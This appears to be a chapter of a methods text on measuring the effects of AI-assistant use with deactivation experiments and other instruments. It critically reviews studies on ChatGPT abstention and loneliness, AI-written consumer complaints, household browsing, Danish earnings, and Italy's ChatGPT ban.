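A deactivation experiment pays a random group of existing users to stop using an AI assistant for a set period and compares them with users who carry on. Few daily users would stop just because a researcher asked them to, but some will for money. The name comes from social media, where people can deactivate an account and restore it later. Zhao and colleagues expect AI researchers to need this design increasingly, because fewer people are left who haven't started using AI assistants.

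The offer of payment is the instrument, so always-takers are the people who keep using the assistant even when offered money to stop. There are hardly any never-takers, because researchers recruit only active users.

### Giving up Facebook before an election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. In late summer 2020, Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations at the top of American users' news feeds. People who clicked stated the weekly payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for one week or for six, and those who would accept $25 a week could join. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 19,857 ended up in the main sample. A parallel experiment on Instagram had 15,585 participants.

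Allcott and colleagues offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Giving the control group a short break shortens the comparison to five weeks, but everyone joins the same kind of study and closes an account in the same way. If only one group had done so, that alone might have changed its members' answers or dropout rate.

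Based on Meta's records, the longer offer cut the number of days people used the platform over the last five weeks by 87% for Facebook and 89% for Instagram. Using the offer as an instrument, Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect of not using the platform at all, compared with using it as much as the average control participant. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user to the 52nd percentile. The estimate for Instagram was 0.041, which wasn't significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes. The implied ITTs are about 0.052 and 0.037, so converting them to instrumental-variable estimates changed them little.

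Between a quarter and a third of participants also had usable tracking data from their phones. Among them, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. Those who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The estimates therefore compare each platform with the apps that replaced it. An earlier Facebook experiment by two of the lead researchers, published in 2020, suggested a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on participants' own reports of what they did.

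### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI assistants between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To qualify, users had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome and accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 entered the experiment.

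Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. Both groups were paid the same daily rate, which came to $80 for 14 days and $5.71 for one, plus $22.25 for completing all the surveys. The control group took a one-day break for two of the reasons Allcott and colleagues had given, to discourage participants from answering as they thought the researchers wanted and to keep dropout rates similar between the groups.

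The blocking software, a Chrome extension, also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations. The list covers every device on the account, so the extension could detect someone using ChatGPT on a phone. The table gives the main effects of the longer break, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
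| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Number of people seen each day | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The effects on satisfaction and time spent socialising were not quite significant. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly either. The interval for working time runs from about −0.20 to 0.11, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

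Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had taken the longer break were now 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the controls (p = 0.02). They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended.

Most participants had not been using ChatGPT for company. 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small requests people would otherwise make to one another, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would normally have sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

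A further analysis attributes some of the fall in loneliness to time spent socialising in the first week, and some to greater satisfaction with social contact. This evidence is weaker because nobody randomised how much participants socialised. Someone who happened to make a new friend that week would have seen more people and felt less lonely, with or without ChatGPT.

### A small effect in a small sample

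Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. With 500 people completing the final survey, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.09. Their main analysis adjusts for each person's initial loneliness and combines surveys from throughout the two weeks, which reduced the standard error to about 0.045, judging by the p-value. They had registered a simpler comparison of the first and last surveys, but they disclose the change and say that a version of that comparison gives estimates of similar size and direction.

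Even a standard error of 0.045 is large for an effect of 0.10. If the true effect were only 0.05, an experiment this precise would produce a significant result about one time in five, and the significant estimates would average about 0.11. The published estimate could easily be twice the true effect. Zhao and colleagues also registered separate hypotheses about loneliness and emotional state, and tested each without correcting for multiple tests. A simple correction would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056.

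Research on social media gives another reason for caution. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. All were much smaller than theirs, and the weighted average improvement was 0.11 standard deviations, nearly twice their own estimate for Facebook.

The effects in the table are ITTs. Zhao and colleagues report complier estimates in a supplement, but the compliance figures allow a rough conversion. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group had abstained throughout, and 92% of the controls had abstained for their one day. Dividing 0.099 by 0.81 gives a reduction in loneliness of about 0.12 standard deviations. If everyone who dropped out of the two-week group had also gone back to AI, only 70% of the original group would have complied, and the estimate would rise to 0.14. Both calculations treat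 someone who sent one message on day 12 as never having stopped, so they probably overstate the effect slightly, as the cut-off for Copilot use did.

### Participants who drop out

Dropout rates differed between the groups despite the one-day break. In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% of controls. A likely reason is that controls had finished earning their $5.71 after one day, while the two-week group could still expect $80. In the Facebook experiment, about 90% of participants finished, and the gap between the groups was only two percentage points.

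Unequal attrition, when more people drop out of one group than another, can create a difference between groups that were alike at the start. Zhao and colleagues' main model uses whatever surveys each person completed. As a check, they gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the people who had dropped out, and the estimates were similar. Both methods assume that dropping out is unrelated to a person's current loneliness after accounting for the recorded information. This assumption would fail if, for example, people in the control group stopped answering surveys because they had become busy with new friends.

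Suppose that giving up AI has no effect on loneliness, and that everyone who would finish the study as a control would also finish it in the two-week group. Then about 12 of every 86 finishers in the two-week group, or 13.5%, would be people who would have dropped out as controls. For dropout alone to produce a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, these people would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations (0.10 / 0.135) less lonely than the other finishers, after adjusting for loneliness at the start.

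At the later follow-up, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of controls responded. By the same calculation, the extra respondents would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations less lonely than the rest to explain the whole result. Selection that strong seems unlikely, because people's loneliness usually changes slowly. Milder selection could still explain part of either result.

Allcott and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds by assuming that the extra finishers all came from one end of the range of outcomes, and their Facebook estimate stayed above zero. Such bounds would be much less informative for the ChatGPT experiment. If its extra finishers were the least lonely 13.5% of their group, they would lower the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations before any adjustment for initial loneliness, which is more than the estimated effect.

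### Participants who know what they gave up

All the outcomes are self-reported, and participants know whether they have given up AI for two weeks. They may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The one-day break makes the two groups' experiences more alike, but people who go without AI for 14 days have far longer to think about its effects and may want to believe that giving it up did them good.

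Some results count against this explanation. Participants eager to please would presumably also have reported a better mood and higher well-being, but neither changed significantly. Participants also reported each day how many people they had interacted with, and wishful thinking is less likely to distort that number than an answer about feeling lonely.

At the follow-up, the two-week group reported still spending less time on AI than the controls, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded time was not close to significant (p = 0.80). The records are too imprecise to prove the self-reports wrong, and they cover only ChatGPT. Still, if participants exaggerated how much they had cut back, they may also have exaggerated the improvement in their social lives.

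Zhao and colleagues also relied on participants to report AI use that their software couldn't detect, such as using Gemini or Claude on a phone. Reporting it might cost a member of the two-week group $80, while a control had only $5.71 to lose. If some people in the two-week group concealed such use, true compliance was lower than 81%, and the complier effect is larger than the rough conversion suggests.

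### People who accept the price

In economics, a person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would give something up. All of Zhao and colleagues' participants had a willingness to accept of $40 a week or less, so the experiment can't estimate the effect of stopping on people who would demand $200, who may rely on AI most.

Leaving out people who would not stop for the payment offered could matter a great deal. Suppose 40% of ChatGPT users would stop for $40, and that stopping lowers their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. The other 60% want more money, perhaps because ChatGPT helps them arrange their social lives or cope with a disability, and stopping would raise their loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. The average effect on all users is then 0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.6 × 0.05, or −0.01. An experiment that recruits only from the first group would correctly find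 an effect of −0.10 for that group, but this is ten times too large for users as a whole.

People may accept a low payment to stop using an assistant for several reasons. Some hardly need it, so stopping probably changes little for them. Others already suspect that they use it too much and welcome a reason to stop, and they may benefit more than most. People who are short of money may accept $40 even though they find the assistant very useful. A researcher can't determine which of these groups is largest from the price at which people join.

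Allcott and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble Facebook and Instagram users in characteristics such as race, education, party and amount of use. They caution that participants may still differ from other users in unobserved ways. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, mostly because few clicked the invitation.

Randomly varying the payment, as in the earlier example of $10 and $50 offers to students, would show whether people who demand more money to stop using an assistant benefit less from stopping. It would be best to recruit people before telling them the amount, so that those who refuse a low offer still answer the surveys.

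### What the money does by itself

Payments can also violate the exclusion restriction, because money may affect people's outcomes even if it doesn't change their use of AI. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) analyses this problem for a randomised tuition subsidy used to estimate the effect of college on earnings. Students who would have gone to college without the subsidy end up with more money and may choose to work less, which lowers their earnings although their education hasn't changed.

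If the subsidy has no effect on students who stay out of college either way, Jones shows that:

estimate = complier effect + (share of always-takers / share of compliers) × effect of the subsidy on always-takers

He gives an example with figures from other research. If a subsidy raises college attendance by half, there are two always-takers for every complier. Replacing loans with grants appears to lower students' later earnings by about 5%. An instrumental-variable estimate of 22% would therefore be too low by 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. The corrected effect of college on compliers' earnings would be 32%.

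The same problem would affect a university that paid students $50 to use an AI assistant. Suppose half the students already use it and the payment gets another 25% of students to start. The existing users also collect $50. If some of them use the money to skip a shift at work and study instead, and this raises the existing users' average grade by half a point, the estimated effect of the assistant will be a full point too high. The problem is especially bad with common chatbots, because many people already use them and few are left to persuade.

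A payment to stop mostly avoids this difficulty, because only people who would have stopped anyway could collect it without changing their behaviour, and few daily users would happen to give up AI during the same two weeks. But compliers still get the money, and Jones's formula includes any effect of the payment on them in the complier effect. An experiment like Zhao and colleagues' therefore estimates the combined effect of giving up AI and receiving $80.

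One group was paid about $74 more than the other, and the money itself could have affected loneliness. The amount seems too small to make most people noticeably less lonely, but the effect on loneliness was also small, and $74 would pay for a few meals with friends. Zhao and colleagues paid the $80 only to people who complied, so participants presumably received it after the two weeks ended. Before then, it could have affected them only if they spent it in advance, so it is less likely to explain the difference in loneliness during that period. By the follow-up they could have spent it, and the difference in loneliness was larger then.

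Jones also considers instruments that punish people instead of paying them, such as a law that makes teenagers stay in school. Teenagers who leave anyway spend time and effort avoiding the authorities, which may reduce their earnings. A deactivation experiment can have a similar effect on people who want the $80 but can't give up AI. They may switch to a phone or an unblocked service and worry about being caught, so the offer changes their experience even though they keep using AI.

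To measure the effect of the money, Jones proposes giving a separate random group the same sum without conditions. In a deactivation experiment, a third group could receive $80 and continue using AI as usual. Comparing this group with the controls would show the effect of the money, and comparing it with the people who stopped would show the effect of stopping, because both groups were paid the same. This works only if the unconditional payment doesn't change how much people use AI, which researchers can check. Participants may also feel differently about $80 they earned than about $80 they were given.

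A cheaper option is to pay everyone the same amount. Raising the payment for all 319 controls from $5.71 to $80 would have cost Zhao and colleagues at most about $24,000. It might also have kept more controls in the study, if they had to complete the surveys to be paid. In the Facebook experiment, paying every control $150 instead of $25 would have cost around $1.8 million.

### Asking people to start

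Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tried to increase use instead. They asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half continued as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants. The people given the daily task became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. But they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

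*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues' pre-trial plan, describes an instruction but mentions no payment for the conversations. Not paying people avoids the problem that Jones describes, but it gives them less reason to comply. Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 participants to finish, enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. They chose the ITT as their main estimate. After the trial, they found that the instruction had substantially raised personal and emotional use of AI.

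Converting the ITT into an effect of use would be harder. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registry entry, states that the researchers didn't see any conversations and that people in both groups kept a private count of the days they talked to AI about personal matters. Participants who had agreed to a daily task may have been reluctant to admit how often they skipped it. If they overstated their use, the estimated effect of each day of conversation would be too small.

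The exclusion restriction is also doubtful. An instruction to discuss your feelings every day may lead you to think more about your problems, even on days you don't open a chatbot. Fréget and colleagues predicted that the conversations might encourage people to dwell on problems instead of solving them. To separate the chatbot's effect from that of daily reflection, a trial needs a group that reflects without AI.

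UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with such a group. Every day for two weeks, students talked to a chatbot, texted another student or wrote a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy when talking to a person. The result suggests that chatbot conversations don't relieve loneliness, but there was no sign that they worsened it, as they did in France.

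A researcher could pay people to have such conversations, which would probably produce a larger first stage. But payment also gives people an incentive to do the least that qualifies. If the condition is one conversation a day, some participants will send a single message and close the window. They will count as fully compliant, although we can learn almost nothing about real conversations from their use. A higher minimum would exclude these token users but also make participants spend longer with the assistant than they would choose to.

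Paying people to switch assistants avoids some of these problems. Suppose researchers pay a random half of a group of ChatGPT users to use Claude for two weeks, and nobody in the group would have used Claude otherwise. Then there are no always-takers, who would be paid for what they already do, and all the compliers switch from ChatGPT. The experiment estimates how much better or worse Claude is than ChatGPT for the compliers, although the estimate also includes any effects of being paid and of having to learn an unfamiliar product.

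### Why stopping need not mirror starting

The French trial and the ChatGPT experiment changed different activities. Fréget and colleagues asked participants to talk with AI about personal matters, while Zhao and colleagues' participants mainly gave up help with practical tasks. The results seem to agree, since loneliness rose when people used AI more and fell when they stopped, but either result could be correct even if the other were due to chance.

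Even for a single activity, the effect of stopping isn't simply the effect of starting with the sign reversed. Consider a person's loneliness in three situations, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Situation | Loneliness |
|---|---|
| She has never used an assistant | 40 |
| She has used one for two years | 46 |
| She used one for two years, then stopped two weeks ago | 44 |

Suppose starting to use an AI assistant raised a woman's loneliness by 6 points. A two-week deactivation experiment would find that stopping lowers it by only 2, because she can't rebuild lapsed friendships in that time. The two effects are equal in size only if a person who stops soon becomes like someone who never started.

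Stopping can also have a larger effect than starting. *This study made me rethink how I use AI*, an article from Digital Trends, describes three randomised experiments with maths and reading tasks. Participants who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help performed worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Comparing people who keep an assistant with people who have just lost it would therefore make the assistant look more useful than comparing them with people who never had one.

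The length of the break matters too. Someone who knows they can use ChatGPT again in two weeks can postpone a difficult report, whereas someone who gives it up for good has to find another way to write it. Allcott and colleagues also note that their experiment changed the behaviour of scattered individuals, and that the effects might differ if many users left at once. Someone who gives up AI alone can ask friends for help, but if her friends had also given it up, they would have more questions of their own and perhaps less time for hers.

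Zhao and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, while the time they normally spent on AI each day made no difference. They suggest that an assistant becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That is plausible, but they didn't randomise how long people had used ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, such as living alone or working from home.

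The difference in loneliness at the follow-up is also hard to explain if loneliness depends only on current AI use. If participants had returned to their old habits, which the ChatGPT records don't rule out, the difference between the groups should have faded. Perhaps people kept up friendships they had revived during the two-week break, so the effect of abstaining outlasted the break. Or they may have continued to use AI less, as they reported, in which case the follow-up partly measures the effect of a longer and milder reduction in use.

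## Instruments that researchers did not randomise

Some things change how much people use AI assistants without any researcher arranging it. Internet access differs between neighbourhoods, some employers encourage chatbot use and others don't, and chatbot services sometimes go down. Researchers can use this variation as an instrument, often with far more people than they could recruit for a trial. Economists call the resulting difference in outcomes the reduced form, which corresponds to the ITT in an experiment.

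The drawback is that nobody drew lots, so the groups being compared may have differed anyway. Let b be the difference in average outcomes that would have existed between them without the instrument. As before, p is the first stage, τ the average effect of use on compliers and g any direct effect of the instrument. Then:

reduced form = p·τ + g + b
estimate = τ + (g + b) / p

Randomisation makes b zero on average, but researchers who use an instrument they did not randomise have to argue that both g and b are negligible. The first-stage estimate can also be wrong if one group would have used assistants more regardless of the instrument.

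### Testing whether assignment is as good as random

Researchers can check whether the groups differed in characteristics such as age or past earnings before the instrument could have affected them. Large differences suggest that assignment wasn't close to random, but groups with similar ages and earnings may still differ in ambition.

If the groups differed beforehand, researchers can subtract the earlier gap from the later one, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one group earned 7% more than another before ChatGPT's release and still earns 7% more two years later. The difference between the two gaps is zero, so the release apparently had no effect on earnings. The groups don't have to be alike, but researchers must assume that their outcomes would have changed at the same rate without the release. They usually check whether the outcomes were changing at the same rate in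 the months before it.

A falsification test is like the earlier check on people whose use can't change, but it often uses data from before the assistant existed. Any effect in this test must come from g or b.

A non-significant test result is reassuring only if the test could have detected a problem large enough to matter. When the first stage is small, even a tiny difference unrelated to AI use matters.

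### Complaints written with AI

Americans in dispute with a bank or credit agency can complain through the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the firm must respond. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written if a commercial AI detector put the probability of AI authorship at 99% or more, and as human-written if it was 5% or less. The AI-written share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024.

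After the release, firms granted some form of relief in 49.3% of AI-written complaints and 39.9% of human-written ones. Controlling for the date and type of complaint reduces the gap to roughly 5 percentage points. To account for other differences between users and non-users, Shin and colleagues used two instruments, measured by zip code in 2017–2021. One is the share of households with internet access, which makes AI easier to use. The other is the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, who may gain more from help with writing. Their main estimate is that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

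Both instruments predict only small differences in AI use. The published statistics imply that about 4% of the 244,407 complaints in this analysis counted as AI-written. At that rate, when a zip code's share of non-English speakers is 10 percentage points higher, its share of AI-written complaints is about 0.1 points higher. The same difference in internet access is associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

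Instruments this weak can't produce such a narrow interval by themselves. In ordinary two-stage least squares, the standard error is roughly the simple comparison's standard error divided by the correlation between the instruments and use. Here the simple comparison has a standard error of about half a point and the correlation is about 0.01, so the two-stage standard error should be close to 50 points, but the reported one is 1 point.

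The extra precision comes from the form of the statistical model. Shin and colleagues predict the probability q that each complaint is AI-written from its zip code, date, product and issue. They subtract this prediction from actual use, divide the result by its standard deviation, and include it as a control when they estimate the effect on relief. In their linear version, the gap in relief between AI-written and human-written complaints with the same q is then:

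gap = 0.069 − 0.005 / √(q(1 − q))

The 6.9 points are the first term. Because q varies far more with the date than with either instrument, the estimate probably depends mostly on how the gap changed as AI use spread.

Shin and colleagues interpret the second term as negative selection, meaning that people who used AI would have been less likely to win relief without it than other people with the same recorded characteristics. If they are right, the simple comparison understates the benefit of AI, and AI most helps people who struggle to make their own case.

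Detection errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose AI always raises the chance of relief by 5.3 points, nobody selects into using it, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written complaints. When the detector flags 1% of all complaints, about half of those flags are mistakes and the apparent benefit halves, but when it flags 9.8%, only about one flag in twenty is a mistake.

| Share of complaints flagged as AI-written | Gap in the published model | Gap from detection errors alone |
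|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 4% | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 9.8% | 5.2 points | 5.0 points |

The detector flagged very little before ChatGPT existed, so its true error rate may be below 0.5%. Shin and colleagues also report that a second detector agreed with it 94.1% of the time, but two tools that each flagged 4% of complaints at random would agree on 92% of all complaints. If the detector makes more mistakes with second-language English, the language instrument changes measured use without changing actual use.

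A more basic problem is that people in neighbourhoods with many immigrants or poor internet access may use different banks, have weaker paperwork or get help from relatives. Shin and colleagues controlled for local income, education and employment, and for the content of each complaint. Neither instrument significantly predicted relief in their falsification test on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022.

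The falsification test could not have detected a direct effect large enough to matter. If AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 points, the language instrument should affect relief through AI by only about 0.003 on the log-odds scale. The test's interval runs from −0.048 to 0.062, so a direct effect ten times as large could have gone unnoticed.

Three randomised experiments in the same paper give better evidence that AI can help. In total, 1,010 people imagined handling complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. Complaints edited by ChatGPT scored 0.31, 0.32 and 0.17 points higher than unedited complaints with the same facts. Better writing therefore seems to help, but the participants weren't paying any compensation themselves, so their ratings can't show how often real firms would change their decisions.

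### Households whose browsing suited ChatGPT

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked the websites that American households visited on home computers from 2021 to 2024. Their instrument is the mix of sites each household visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A language model listed five main activities for each site and judged which ones ChatGPT could do or assist with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites where at least four of the five activities met that test, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. Facebook and Netflix scored zero.

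Households whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The first-stage F-statistic is 104, so the difference is clearly real, but it is small. The next table shows changes in browsing time between 2022 and 2024 across 42,886 households, with intervals calculated from the published test statistics.

| Type of site | Change with one standard deviation more exposure | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT | Approximate 95% interval |
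|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | +4% | 4.5 times as much time | 1.1 to 19 times |
| Productive | 0% | No change | 0.4 to 2.8 times |
| All sites | +3% | 3.5 times as much time | 1.3 to 9.5 times |

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT makes productive tasks such as studying and job hunting more efficient and so frees time for leisure. But their finding that productive time is unchanged is very imprecise, since the data are compatible with that time falling by more than half or nearly tripling.

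The estimated increases are also hard to believe. In late 2024, ChatGPT took up 0.40% of all browsing time, and 16.3% of households had used it. If users and non-users browsed for the same amount of time, ChatGPT accounted for about 2.5% of users' browsing. Such light use seems unlikely to have more than tripled their total time on the computer. If productive time didn't fall, the additional hours must have come from activities the data don't cover, such as watching television or using a phone.

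The data omit phones, which may be part of the explanation. If exposure also led an equal number of households to use ChatGPT only on a phone, the true first stage would be 5 points. The estimated effect would then be to roughly double leisure rather than multiply it by 4.5.

Browsing in more and less exposed households may also have been following different trends already. Dividing by a first stage of 0.025 multiplies any unrelated difference by 40, so leisure browsing in more exposed households needed to grow only 4% faster over two years to produce the whole result. Many people who used Quizlet and Indeed in 2021 were presumably studying or looking for work. Some of them would have finished by 2024 and had more time for games, even without ChatGPT.

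Blank and colleagues argue that the precise mix of sites visited in 2021 is unlikely to be related to events in people's lives years later. However, some later events are fairly predictable, such as the end of a course. The researchers should avoid some of this problem because they compare households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area and control for the broad categories of sites each household visited.

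They also found no significant differences in browsing trends during the year before ChatGPT's release. The increase in leisure came mainly in 2024, when the effect of exposure on adoption was growing fastest. That timing supports their conclusion, since a steady drift would have shown up earlier. But a drift of 2% a year would be easy to miss in four quarters of data, and students who graduated in 2023 would also have changed their habits at about the same time as the increase.

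The results also depend on the design. In an earlier version of *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) measured exposure from July 2021 to June 2022 and pooled the data differently. They reported that productive browsing fell and total browsing hardly changed. Leisure browsing rose in both versions, so that result is the most secure, though the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

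### Employers that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a much larger first stage in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included teaching, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% of workers had used one for work, compared with 47% elsewhere. Among otherwise similar workers, the difference was 36.3 percentage points.

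Employers that encourage chatbot use tend to be younger firms and are more often private than other employers, and a firm with twice the productivity of another is 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage it. But all the recorded firm characteristics together explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. We would expect such a low figure if employers chose their policies almost at random, but also if their choices depended on things that official records don't cover, such as how ambitious the managers are.

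The first stage may be somewhat too large, because workers reported both their own use and their employer's policy, and keen users may be more likely to notice encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this by replacing each worker's report of the policy with coworkers' reports, and their findings held.

The main analysis of earnings compares chatbot users with non-users before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and doesn't use employers' policies. Users earned about 7% more than similar non-users, but they already did before the release. The difference-in-differences estimate up to June 2024 is close to zero, and its confidence interval excludes effects larger than 1%.

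A user's career might still have changed for unrelated reasons just as chatbots arrived. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workers by their employer's policy, regardless of whether they used a chatbot. In all 11 occupations, earnings changed no differently for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use than for other workers. This comparison gives a reduced-form estimate, so a 1% effect on encouraged workers would imply an effect of 1 / 0.363, or about 2.8%, on the workers who took up chatbots because of the policy.

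Dividing in this way would be hard to justify, because encouragement, like the second set of emails in Chile, probably helps existing users too. Employers that encourage chatbots often provide training and their own versions, and their workers who use chatbots report benefits 10% to 40% greater than users at other employers do. Humlum and Vestergaard recognise that separating the effects of better use from those of new use would require an instrument that makes chatbots easier to adopt without making them more useful.

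This is less of a problem for a finding of no effect. If chatbots had raised pay substantially, something else at employers that encouraged their use would have had to hold pay down by about the same amount to hide the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of that, and 97% of workers said that chatbots hadn't changed their earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, extended the records to December 2024. They again found no effect on earnings or hours, this time ruling out average effects larger than 2%. The result held when they relied only on differences in employers' policies. They now present their comparison of workers' use and reported benefits across employers as descriptive.

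Difference-in-differences can't detect a change that affects users and non-users equally, such as a fall in pay across a whole occupation. To check for such changes, Humlum and Vestergaard looked at the 11 occupations' combined share of hours and earnings in the Danish economy, which stayed at about 20%. A stable share makes a large general effect unlikely, though other trends could hide a small one.

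Users differed from non-users in one respect, which was that more of them had recently changed occupation. By December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Chatbots may have helped them enter unfamiliar work, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. The employer comparison seems to favour the second explanation, because workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than others to change occupation, although far more of them used chatbots.

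### Outages and bans

An outage or a ban cuts off many people's access to an assistant at once, whatever their circumstances. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain.

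In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian users became 2.4 percentage points more likely to produce some output on a given day, an increase of about 10%. Experienced users' overall output didn't change. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been wasting beginners' time.

The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so the study has no first stage. If the ban stopped 10% of the less experienced users from using it, those people would have had to become 24 percentage points more likely to be active each day, about twice their normal rate, to account for the whole result. The implied effect would be larger if the ban stopped fewer people.

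Holidays could also explain the result. Easter fell on 9 April that year, so the first working days of the ban were in Holy Week, when many people in Spain take time off. If Spanish programmers worked less, Italians would appear to work more by comparison. Experienced programmers take holidays too, which counts against this explanation, although students may make up more of the inexperienced group.

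Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference in trends before the ban. They also found no comparable effect on actions that ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as making a project public. A holiday should have affected those actions too, but they are probably rare, so a change would be hard to detect.

Outages happen more often than bans and usually last hours. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses them to study how ChatGPT affects learning. It measures use by how closely students' answers resemble ChatGPT's, and its instrument is the number of seconds of outage between a student's first and last submission for a question.

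This definition makes the instrument depend partly on how long a student takes to finish a question. During a two-hour outage, someone who finishes in ten minutes can record at most ten minutes of outage, while someone who struggles for two hours can record all of it. The analysis accounts for students who are always slow and questions that are always hard, but not for a student who finds a particular question difficult. Counting the outage in a fixed period after each student's first submission would avoid this problem, as long as the outage didn't affect when students started.

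Even a random outage wouldn't identify the effect of sustained use, because people can postpone work until the assistant returns, as they can during a two-week break from ChatGPT. Suppose a programmer normally completes ten tasks a day, but completes six during an outage and fourteen the next day. Losing the assistant would appear to cut output by 40% if we measured only the day of the outage, but total output over the two days is unchanged.

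Outages are even less useful for studying outcomes that change slowly. A few hours without ChatGPT can't noticeably change someone's salary, and one interrupted exercise is little evidence of what a student learns in a term. *AI Meets the Classroom* partly addresses this by also adding up outages over all previous questions. But if ChatGPT were down for 1% of the time students spent studying, the average student would lose only 1% of their access, so the first stage for a term's use would be tiny.

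The effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on beginners shrank after two days, and there are signs that Italians quickly got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A longer ban therefore doesn't guarantee a longer period without the assistant. Short interruptions are more useful for finding out which tasks people currently rely on an assistant for. In the longer comparison, for example, experienced Italian programmers closed fewer reported problems, which suggests that they had been using ChatGPT for debugging.

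### What found and randomised instruments can support

Instruments that researchers did not randomise can be used to study outcomes that few trials are large enough to study. In Denmark, changes in earnings among similar workers have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. If encouragement raised chatbot use by 36 percentage points and use raised earnings by 2%, an experiment would need about 54,000 workers by the earlier formula. It would also have to follow them for a year or more, whereas the Danish records already existed.

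The size of the first stage matters even more without randomisation. A 1% difference in the outcome that is unrelated to AI use shifts the estimated effect of use by about 2.8% in the Danish study and about 40% in the household study. Employers' policies can therefore support a fairly firm conclusion that chatbots had little effect on users' pay, while the browsing data can at most suggest that ChatGPT users spent more time on leisure.

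In a randomised trial, the ITT is at least a sound estimate of the effect of the encouragement. With an instrument that researchers did not randomise, the reduced form mixes any effect of the instrument with existing trends if neighbourhoods or households were already diverging.

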